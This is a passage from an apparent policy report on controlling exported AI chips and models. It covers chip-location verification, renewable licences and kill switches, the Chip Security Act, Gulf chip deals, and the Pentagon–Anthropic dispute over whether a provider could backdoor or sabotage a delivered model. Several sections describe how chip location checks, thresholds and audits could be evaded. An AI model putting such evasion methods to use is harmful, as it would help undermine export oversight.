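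The bureau has given itself some power over chips that were abroad before the rule existed. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The bureau can prevent the owner of chips in Norway from buying more, though it cannot switch off the ones already there. This threat is serious for a company that rents out chips, since its customers want the newest ones, but matters much less to a ministry that has all the chips it needs.

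The bureau also has to detect breaches. A shipment of chips passes through customs, but a customer in Shanghai can log in to a Norwegian server without any official noticing, and can rent it through a front company. The rule therefore makes data centres and chip sellers check who owns and controls their customers, which leaves much of the detection to companies that lose business if a customer fails the check.

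### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can. A Brazilian ministry that needs computing power quickly may end up renting it from the American company, so the machines stay with a provider that Washington can direct. If the ministry buys its own chips instead, US officials can review the sale and attach conditions to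 the licence.

The bureau has threatened governments as well as companies. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that they could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export-control system. This gives Malaysia's government a reason to police data centres for the United States, which has no inspectors of its own in most of them.

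### How many chips the threshold allows

Computing power counts as significant under the rule when it exceeds a total processing performance of 12,000,000. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 servers of eight chips each. Each newer chip has a higher score, so fewer are needed to reach the threshold.

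With 760 H100s, a company could train Kimi K2, the Chinese open-weight model from the earlier calculation, in nearly four months. Training the model took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The 760 chips perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second if they run at 40 per cent of their rated speed, which is typical of a well-managed training run. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years.

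A company could try to stay below the limit by renting 400 chips at each of two sites. The rule counts the sites together if they are "linked", meaning that their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Training a single model across both sites requires such a link, because the chips exchange data constantly during training. A company that only wants to run a finished model can put a separate copy at each site and leave the sites unconnected. The threshold therefore limits training, the bureau's stated concern, more effectively than it limits use.

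It is also unclear how to count a customer that rents 800 chips for a weekend, since TPP measures a machine's speed, not how much work it does. Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. The bureau will accept comments until January 19, 2027.

The United States has been less strict about some chips that stay in China. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers applications to send chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case, if each chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and meets a limit on memory bandwidth. The bureau still presumes it will deny applications to send chips to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to install a chip in Shanghai but not in Norway.

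### Locating a chip by the delay in its answer

Licence conditions about a chip's destination have little effect if nobody checks where the chip goes. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smugglers typically use a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

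Satellite navigation is no help, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The most developed alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It works as follows:

1. The verifier sets up a "landmark" server at a known place near the chip's permitted location.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
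4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows which chip has answered.
5. The verifier multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of light. The chip cannot be farther away than the result.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

300 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. A cautious verifier would still use 1,500 kilometres, because a smuggler might use a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at nearly full speed. The chip is usually much closer than either limit because cables bend and network equipment adds delay.

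Suppose a chip should be in southern Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so a response within 10 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out. It is harder to show that a chip in Hanoi is outside China, because the border is less than 150 kilometres away. The chip would have to respond to a landmark in the same city within about 0.9 milliseconds, and one slow piece of network equipment could use up that time.

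An owner can delay a chip's response to a location check but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. A fast response is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow response may only mean that the network is busy, so the verifier has to follow up with an inspection.

The weak point is the secret key, because the landmark locates whatever device holds it, which may no longer be the chip. A smuggler who extracts the key can send the chip to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to respond in its place. TEE.fail extracted such a key from an Intel processor. Extracting one from an NVIDIA chip would be a different task, and a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to repeat it for each one. That makes fraud difficult on a large scale, but perhaps manageable for a government that needs only a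 few hundred chips.

Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers from Google's cloud as landmarks. *Transformer* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small beside the $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips that smugglers took into China in three months, according to a *Financial Times* investigation. The chips would also need an update to their firmware, or built-in software, which might cost less than $1 million.

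### NVIDIA's own tracking software

NVIDIA already sells software for this purpose, called Fleet Intelligence. It infers a chip's location from data the server reports and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers use it to show the Bureau of Industry and Security which chips they have and where they are. By NVIDIA's count, the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it.

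Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's announcement gave no starting date, did not list the chips covered and did not explain what happens to an operator that refuses. NVIDIA also did not disclose how many chips it has sold in total, so nobody outside the company can tell what share 100,000 represents. The software relies on signed reports, which NVIDIA supports only for its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

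Voltgrid News also reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that delay measurements are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres. The measurements also don't show who is using the chip. A chip in Norway would pass every location check even if a company in Shanghai were renting it, so the data-centre rule needs customer records as well.

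NVIDIA can make customers cooperate because they want its next chips. Tom's Hardware reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. The November requirement does not apply to a defence ministry that bought its chips outright and runs them for its own use, because the ministry is not a neocloud. If its site has no outside connection, the chips cannot respond to a landmark server, and the exporter would have to send someone to count them. NVIDIA conducts such checks at customers' sites after delivery.

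Tracking can show the exporting state that a chip has moved. The state can then prosecute the seller or cut off future supplies, but the chip keeps running.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

To stop a chip that has already been delivered, the exporter would need a control inside it. One proposal, often called offline licensing, is a chip that works only for as long as someone keeps renewing its permission. The licensor could be the chipmaker or a government office, and the procedure would run roughly like this:

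1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a means of recognising the licensor's signature.
2. The owner asks the licensor for a licence. The licensor can first demand evidence of where the chip is and who uses it.
3. The licensor signs a small file that allows this one chip to perform a certain number of operations.
4. The chip checks the signature, makes sure that nobody has used the file before, and adds the allowance to an internal counter.
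5. The counter runs down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or becomes too slow to be useful.

The owner can carry each signed file into an isolated building on a memory stick, so the chip needs no network connection. The exporting state can stop the chip by no longer signing files, so disconnecting the site does not protect the client as it would against a remote command.

Counting operations does not require a clock that the owner cannot turn back, but it makes the licence's expiry date uncertain. An H100 running at full rated speed for 90 days performs about 7.7 × 10^21 16-bit operations. If the licensor allows that many and the owner runs the chip at 40 per cent of its rated speed, the allowance lasts 225 days. An owner that expects a dispute can also save its allowance for its most important work.

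The shorter the licence, the more sudden harm the exporting state can do. The licence applies to the chip and stops every model on it, so a ministry with 90 days left would not be helped by installing a different model, even if it could just about do so in the thirteen weeks assumed earlier. It would need other chips, and buying and installing those could take a year or more. A one-day licence would give the exporter even more power, but armed forces would object to it as they would to a one-day decryption key.

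A simpler idea is a remote off-switch that shuts the chip down when it receives a signed command. The client can defeat it by blocking the command, for example by disconnecting the machine from the network. The switch would work best on chips in commercial data centres, which have to stay online to earn money.

Neither mechanism would have much effect on chips already in use. A manufacturer might add a licence check to some of them through a firmware update, but their owners would have good reason not to install it. Circuits designed into the chip would be harder to remove than firmware, but Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. A client that fears such a change can stock up on existing chips in the meantime.

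| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | Power the exporter gains |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reports a chip's identity and location | On the market: NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence | To observe |
| Delay measurement with separate landmark servers | Demonstrated on H100s | To observe |
| Renewable licence for a whole AI chip | Published designs, no known product | To cut off and to set conditions |
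| Remote off-switch in an AI chip | Proposals; NVIDIA denies that its chips have one | To cut off |

Commercial products use some of the same techniques for other purposes. Intel, for example, has sold server processors with features that stayed locked until the customer paid to activate them. Those customers had little reason to attack the lock, since they could pay to open it. A chip licensing system would have to withstand attacks by a government that owned the chip and had been refused a licence.

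### If an adversary captures the switch

NVIDIA objects to off-switches mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 it argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It added that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

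An adversary could capture even a licensing system that buyers knew about, with effects that depend on its design. Someone who stole the signing key for a remote off-switch could shut down every connected chip that responded to it, perhaps during a war. A stolen key for renewable licences would instead let the thief issue unlimited licences, which would end the exporter's control but leave the chips running. To stop those chips, the attacker would have to keep the licensor from issuing new licences until the existing ones ran out.

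Renewable licences are therefore the safer design for everyone who depends on the chips, though they also carry risks. A fault in the code that checks licences could give an intruder access to the chip, and a bankrupt or careless licensor could do as much damage as a hostile one. A licensor can make theft of its signing key harder by splitting the key among several offices, so that no single thief or official can use it. It can also issue new licences well before the old ones expire. But longer licences, though safer for the client, give the exporter less power to coerce it.

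If the manufacturer builds the same circuits into every chip, the exporting state is also at risk. American companies and armed forces use large numbers of NVIDIA chips, so anyone who seized control of the switch could do more damage in the United States than in any client state. A separate export version would avoid this, but the manufacturer would have to make a second product, and every foreign buyer would know that theirs was the version with the switch.

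NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the argument, since foreign customers might buy fewer chips if they feared a shutdown, but the security problem is still real. The objection is much weaker against location checks, which do not need a switch, as Transformer points out.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would make tracking compulsory under US law. As of December 9, 2026, it had not become law, but it was part of a defence bill that Congress was expected to pass within days. Accounts of its progress can seem to conflict because they describe different stages of the legislative process.

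Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text in March 2026. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House narrowly passed its own defence bill on July 22, but that Senate Democrats had already blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

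Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three chip bills on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the negotiators needed. A senior House Republican released the negotiated text on December 8. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text includes the Chip Security Act and would go to the House Rules Committee the next day, then to both chambers for final votes. The president would then have to sign it.

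The Chip Security Act may require less than its reputation suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March text, which requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and regular audits at the buyer's site are enough if the Commerce Department chooses them. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The March text also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill.

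The negotiated text may differ in detail from the March version. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) describe "new requirements for businesses to track their chips". They also quote a former White House official, Chris McGuire, who says the defence bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would give the data-centre rule a firmer legal basis, and NVIDIA supports a law to do this. None of the accounts mentions an off-switch.

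### China's questions about the H20

Buyers have reacted to the possibility of built-in control. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had made less powerful so that it could be sold in China under US export limits. The regulator pointed to American proposals for tracking exported chips and to claims that the technology for shutting them down remotely was mature. According to Transformer, the Chip Security Act probably added to China's concerns, although Congress had not passed it and it would not have required an off-switch.

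NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and published its general argument against kill switches a few days later. It could not easily prove the denial. To show that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden function, NVIDIA would have to open its designs and firmware to the people who suspect it. Even then, they would need to check that the chips they had bought matched the designs.

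Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to fear of a backdoor, because Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and had reason to encourage doubts about American ones. The American industry took the risk to sales seriously. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements, and critics warned that the requirements could drive foreign buyers to competitors such as Huawei.

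Chinese companies have been less cautious than their government. Vendors in a Shenzhen market openly sold smuggled H100s in 2025, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate in December 2026 that computers containing its chips were still being smuggled into China. NVIDIA made $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from legal sales of less advanced chips, according to Faisal. The buyers presumably knew of the government's suspicions, but Chinese manufacturers could not yet supply enough chips of the same quality.

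## Contracts and agreements between governments

Exporters also try to keep control by requiring promises from the client. The client makes some to the provider in a sales contract, and others to the exporting state in the conditions of an export licence or an agreement between governments. Promises cannot physically stop a model, so their value depends on whether the exporter would find out about a breach and what it could then do to the client.

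### What the client promises

| Promise | While the provider runs the service | Once the client holds readable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The provider can refuse requests or suspend the account | The provider may never learn of a breach |
| No onward transfer | The client has only the model's answers to pass on | The client can pass on a copy and keep the original |
| Inspection | The provider can consult its own records | Inspectors depend on what the client shows them |
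| Security standards | The provider applies them | The client applies them, and auditors visit now and then |
| Who operates the site | The operator can lock the client out | The client can dismiss the operator and keep the model |
| Termination | The service stops | The client loses the right to use the model, which still runs |

Suppose the defence ministry in the earlier example has agreed not to use its model to choose targets. If the provider hosts the model, the provider's classifiers can block requests about targets. But if the ministry runs readable weights on a closed network, the provider sees no requests and has no account to suspend. It would probably learn of a breach only through a leak, and the model would keep running during any legal dispute.

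A provider could sue a foreign government that breaks its contract, but governments are generally immune from suit in foreign courts. Many countries, including the United States, make an exception for commercial dealings, yet US law still protects a foreign state's military property from seizure. Sellers therefore often prefer arbitration, where both sides agree in advance to accept a private panel's decision. Courts in more than 170 countries will enforce such decisions under a 1958 convention. But the provider usually wins only money, and a ministry that badly needs the model may be willing to pay and keep using it.

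The threat to withhold future supplies works better, because the exporter can carry it out without a court. A ministry that wants the next model or replacement chips has a reason to comply even where nobody can inspect its machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the same pressure in its November 2026 chip rule. In addition to the penalties for countries, the rule provides for temporary export bans on foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion, or their placement on the Entity List, the bureau's main trade blacklist.

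### What happens when inspectors check weapons

The United States already runs a large system for checking what foreign governments do with American technology. Under the Arms Export Control Act, governments that buy American weapons agree to use them only for approved purposes, such as self-defence, to keep them secure, and not to pass them on without US consent. The Pentagon monitors sales between governments through its Golden Sentry programme, and the State Department checks companies' direct sales through Blue Lantern.

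Most equipment gets only routine checks. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, inspectors visit the storage sites and compare serial numbers with the delivery records. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue or incomplete for about $1 billion (59 per cent) of the $1.7 billion worth of such equipment sent to Ukraine. There were few inspectors, and they were working in a war zone. The audit did not examine whether anyone had diverted the equipment.

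Checking how a client uses a weapon is harder than checking that the client still has it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the State Department could not show that it had investigated any possible unauthorised use of American equipment supplied to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. For another 2022 report, on Central America, Pentagon officials told the GAO that they had not designed Golden Sentry, their monitoring programme, to verify how recipients used their equipment.

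Inspectors could count AI chips much as they count missiles, since each chip has a serial number and a client that gives one away no longer has it. But model weights can be copied, so an inspector might find the original file in place while a copy runs in another country. Checking how a client uses a model on its own machines would require logs that the client could not edit, and a foreign ministry would be reluctant to let outsiders read them.

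### From the G42 deal to the Gulf agreements

The United States' agreements in the Gulf rely more on deciding who gets chips and who runs them than on inspecting model weights. They grew out of a deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman was also the UAE's national security adviser. In April 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials had worried about G42's Chinese suppliers, and the company had agreed to remove Huawei equipment.

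Microsoft and G42 signed a binding security agreement after consulting the US and UAE governments, but did not publish the text. According to a Reuters report in May 2024, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments, without relying on UAE courts. The US government thus left Microsoft, which had a large investment in G42, to enforce promises that mattered mainly to the government. Microsoft could also stop providing cloud services to G42, which was probably a stronger threat than the penalties.

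In May 2025, the governments of the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of five gigawatts. G42 was to build it, and American companies were to operate the data centres and sell cloud services across the region. The White House said the UAE would align its national security rules with those of the United States, including protections against diversion, and would finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

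The first large approval for G42 was much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. The United States and Saudi Arabia also signed a memorandum on AI that month. The White House said it would give the kingdom American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence. The 2025 announcements did not state a share for American companies in Saudi Arabia, although one was reported for the UAE.

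The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed with Qatar on November 23 to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, and up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company. The conditions cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. The department says its earlier deals in the region contain similar requirements.

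If Qatar and the United States had a dispute, the US government could give orders to the American companies running two-thirds of the chips. It could not give orders to QAI, but it could refuse to authorise exports of chips that had not yet shipped. Such a refusal would have a large effect in 2027, when many deliveries might still be outstanding, and a much smaller one once QAI had all 100,000 chips. Even 100,000 older H100s would be more than 130 times the number that counts as significant under the November chip rule, and could in principle train Kimi K2 in about a day.

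The Qatar announcement omits the terms that would matter most in a dispute: which customers QAI must refuse, how often American officials may visit, what counts as a breach, and whether a breach would affect chips already installed. The published accounts of the Emirati and Saudi agreements have similar gaps. US law lets the Commerce Department keep export licence applications confidential, so outsiders may never see the detailed conditions. Secrecy may help protect the sites against attack, but it also prevents anyone outside the governments and companies from judging whether the conditions are strict or whether officials enforce them.

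### The American AI Exports Program

The United States takes a more standardized approach with other countries. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote full-stack AI exports. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to submit packages that US officials could offer to foreign buyers. Every package must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security, and applications.

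The rules deal mainly with who supplies each layer.

- An American company must lead the consortium. The largest supplier in each layer, by value, must be a member.
- American content should make up at least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware, although officials can accept less.
- Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of any company that owns a model in the package.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

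The terms are easier for open-weight models, since a package may include one from a non-American developer as long as an American-controlled company installs, adapts, secures and supports it. A French open-weight model could therefore qualify, but a Chinese one could not. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" may supply the main hardware or the models for a package sold in its own country, which makes the client less dependent on American suppliers.

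In return, the US government may recommend the package to foreign governments, review export licences for it sooner and refer its members to federal lenders. The call for proposals guarantees none of this and states that designation does not ensure approval of an export licence.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The department designated its first 33 consortia on November 16, about two months later than its timetable implied. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program.

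One of the 33 consortia belongs to the American software company Salesforce. According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), the consortium's package runs on Salesforce's cloud system and uses the company's own and other developers' models. Applications for a second kind of consortium opened on November 30. According to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), these "on-demand" groups form for a particular deal and need to supply only the layers it requires.

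The scheme gives the US government less lasting influence than its scale suggests. Applicants must say who will build, own and operate the system, but the rules do not require the operator to be American or the client to accept inspections or limits on its use of the models. A client that buys Salesforce's package depends on an American company because the service runs on that company's cloud, and it would be just as dependent if it bought the same service without the government's help.

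Federal financing could extend the US government's control over exported AI systems. A Commerce Department request for comments, published in the Federal Register in October 2025, lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance among the available tools. A lender can set conditions that apply until the borrower repays the loan, and can withhold instalments it has not yet paid out. Export licences can also carry conditions that still apply after delivery. The official recommendations, trade events and faster reviews help companies make a sale but give the government no power over the system afterwards.

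The bar on Chinese suppliers keeps them out of the export package at the time of sale, but the rules do not stop a client from later connecting Chinese equipment or installing a Chinese model. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Such deals give the client little it could not have bought for itself, so Washington can demand little in return.

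### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A provider that still runs a service can enforce limits on its use by withdrawing it, as Microsoft did with an Israeli defence unit in September 2025. *The Guardian* had reported in August that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft withdrew only the services involved and continued its other work for the Israeli military.

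Microsoft switched off the services easily, but it had struggled to detect the breach. In May it had announced that a review found no evidence of the Israeli military breaking its terms, and it reached a different conclusion only after the newspaper's report. A provider that promises not to read its customers' data may have to rely on leaks to learn how they use its services.

The unit also had time to prepare. *The Guardian* reported that the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, Microsoft enforced its terms without doing much harm to the operation it objected to. The unit lost a supplier, but moving stored recordings is easier than rebuilding a system around a different AI model.

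### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the terms for models installed inside the Pentagon's own networks. Anthropic was supplying its own government, so the case did not involve an export, but the two sides argued in court about whether Anthropic could alter or disable the model after delivery. Every foreign ministry would ask the same question.

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy governing its use permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical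 means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the models.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The commercial version had safeguards that could intervene during use, whereas Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded risk scores. The monitor could not change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

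In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it.

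Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, set out the technical case in a memorandum dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. According to S&P Global, a government lawyer argued at a hearing in March that Anthropic might use future software updates to interfere with operations.

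Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Its evidence in the California case explains why:

- Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and has no access to it afterwards.
- An installed model is a fixed set of numbers, so it does not learn or deteriorate on its own.
- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests.
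- It cannot update the model as a company updates ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one.
- Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for use.

The government did not rebut this evidence. Its own files described no technical means by which Anthropic could reach an installed model, and by the August ruling its lawyers had largely abandoned the claim that it could. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose inner workings users cannot inspect. Instead, they argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", before delivering it.

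Both sides therefore treated the next delivery as the main point at which Anthropic could affect the Pentagon's systems, but they disagreed about whether it would. The judge found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage a model, and noted that the government's files contained no discussion of why testing before deployment would fail to catch hidden biases. That finding concerns the evidence against one company and doesn't establish that tests can find every behaviour a provider might conceal.

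The evidence about access came mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it was harmless. But the government had the machines and a strong motive to find a backdoor, so its failure to describe one is some evidence that none existed. The result applies to models that the provider hands over completely. A foreign ministry whose provider still administers the machines, holds the decryption keys or hosts the model would be in a different position, even if it had bought the same model.

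On August 27 the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She had already blocked the measures in March. A federal appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation in a parallel case, which was still undecided when she ruled. Neither the ruling nor the earlier injunction obliged the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

The case also suggests roughly how long a large client might need to replace a model. Anthropic's models were gone from the Treasury Department's systems within about a week of the president's order. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days, or nearly 26 weeks, twice the replacement time assumed for the ministry in the earlier example. Anthropic wrote in its complaint that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, which helps explain the longer deadline. The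 installed models could keep working in the meantime, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move to another supplier.

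## Updates, retraining and support for exported military AI

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, both sides treated the next version of the model as the company's main chance to affect an installed system. A provider can also withhold the next version. The client's model then runs exactly as before, while enemy equipment and rival models change and known faults go unrepaired. The exporting state can do this without an off switch, even if the client holds readable weights on a disconnected network.

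The F-35, an American fighter that depends heavily on software, is a useful precedent. In March 2025 more than 1,100 were in service with 16 armed forces, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025).

### What F-35 operators need from the United States

All F-35 operators draw on a shared pool of spare parts. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has kept key data rights that owners would need to do more of their own repairs. Many electronic components are sealed, and owners have to send them to designated sites, as TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains. Even the US Air Force regrets not getting the data rights, because their absence has slowed its repairs, according to Losey's *Allvin* (2025). A computer network called ALIS, which is being replaced by ODIN, manages parts and maintenance and loads mission plans onto the aircraft. The United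 States also manages the software upgrades that let the F-35 carry new weapons.

The support that most resembles retraining an AI model is the mission data file. This is a library of radars, missiles and other threats, which the aircraft uses to identify what its sensors pick up and to plot a route that is hard to detect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* and Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* describe how engineers keep it current:

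1. The aircraft's sensors record the signals they meet during a flight.
2. After landing, the operator sends the recordings to a reprogramming centre in the United States.
3. Engineers look for signals that have changed and decide whether the changes matter.
4. They revise the file and test it in a laboratory on the aircraft's own electronic warfare equipment, with simulators imitating enemy radars.
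5. The operator loads the new file onto its aircraft.

The US Air Force used to do this once or twice a year. In 2021 it set up the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, partly to do it fast enough for a war.

Some foreign customers send staff to help prepare the data. In the laboratory that serves Britain and Australia, 40 British and 20 Australian personnel work with 30 Americans, according to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*. The laboratory for Norway and Italy has 15 foreigners and 35 Americans. Forty Americans prepare the data for all the other foreign customers. But the laboratories are at an air base in Florida, and US policy forbids these countries to run independent tests outside the continental United States. Italy sent its first specialist there in 2017 and finished its first file of its own in 2022. In 2009 the United States refused Britain's request for a laboratory in Britain,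 according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ. Britain could withdraw its 40 specialists in a dispute, but they would have no laboratory at home.

### The "kill switch" debate of 2025

In March 2025 the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, and newspapers across Europe asked whether Washington could also disable its allies' F-35s. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’*, 2025). Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that remote disabling was possible.

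In *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, published on the website of the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft from outside and that Switzerland needed no consent to use it in its own defence. The department added that Switzerland's American air-to-air missiles keep working without software upgrades, which the country is free to decline. But it conceded that full independence would require developing whole systems in Switzerland, which it considered unrealistic.

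All these officials had an interest in reassuring people, since they were selling the aircraft or had chosen to buy it. They were probably right about the switch, because TWZ, which was much more critical, found no evidence of one either. But when TWZ asked the programme office about the procedures for disconnecting a country from support, the office replied with general remarks about partnership and well-established agreements.

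Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at CNAS, told Breaking Defense that without software updates the aircraft "could fly, but would be much more likely to be shot down". She said they would not keep flying for long without American parts and maintenance staff. That month, Portugal and Canada said they were reconsidering their options for future fighters.

### How an unsupported fleet would decline

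Analysts disagree about how quickly the decline would happen. *The Aviationist* expects that an F-35 cut off from parts and the maintenance network could still fly but would be much harder to maintain. TWZ expects a whole fleet to quickly start becoming unusable. The timings below are rough estimates based on how often operators need each kind of support.

| What the United States withholds | Effect | When it begins to hurt |
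|---|---|---|
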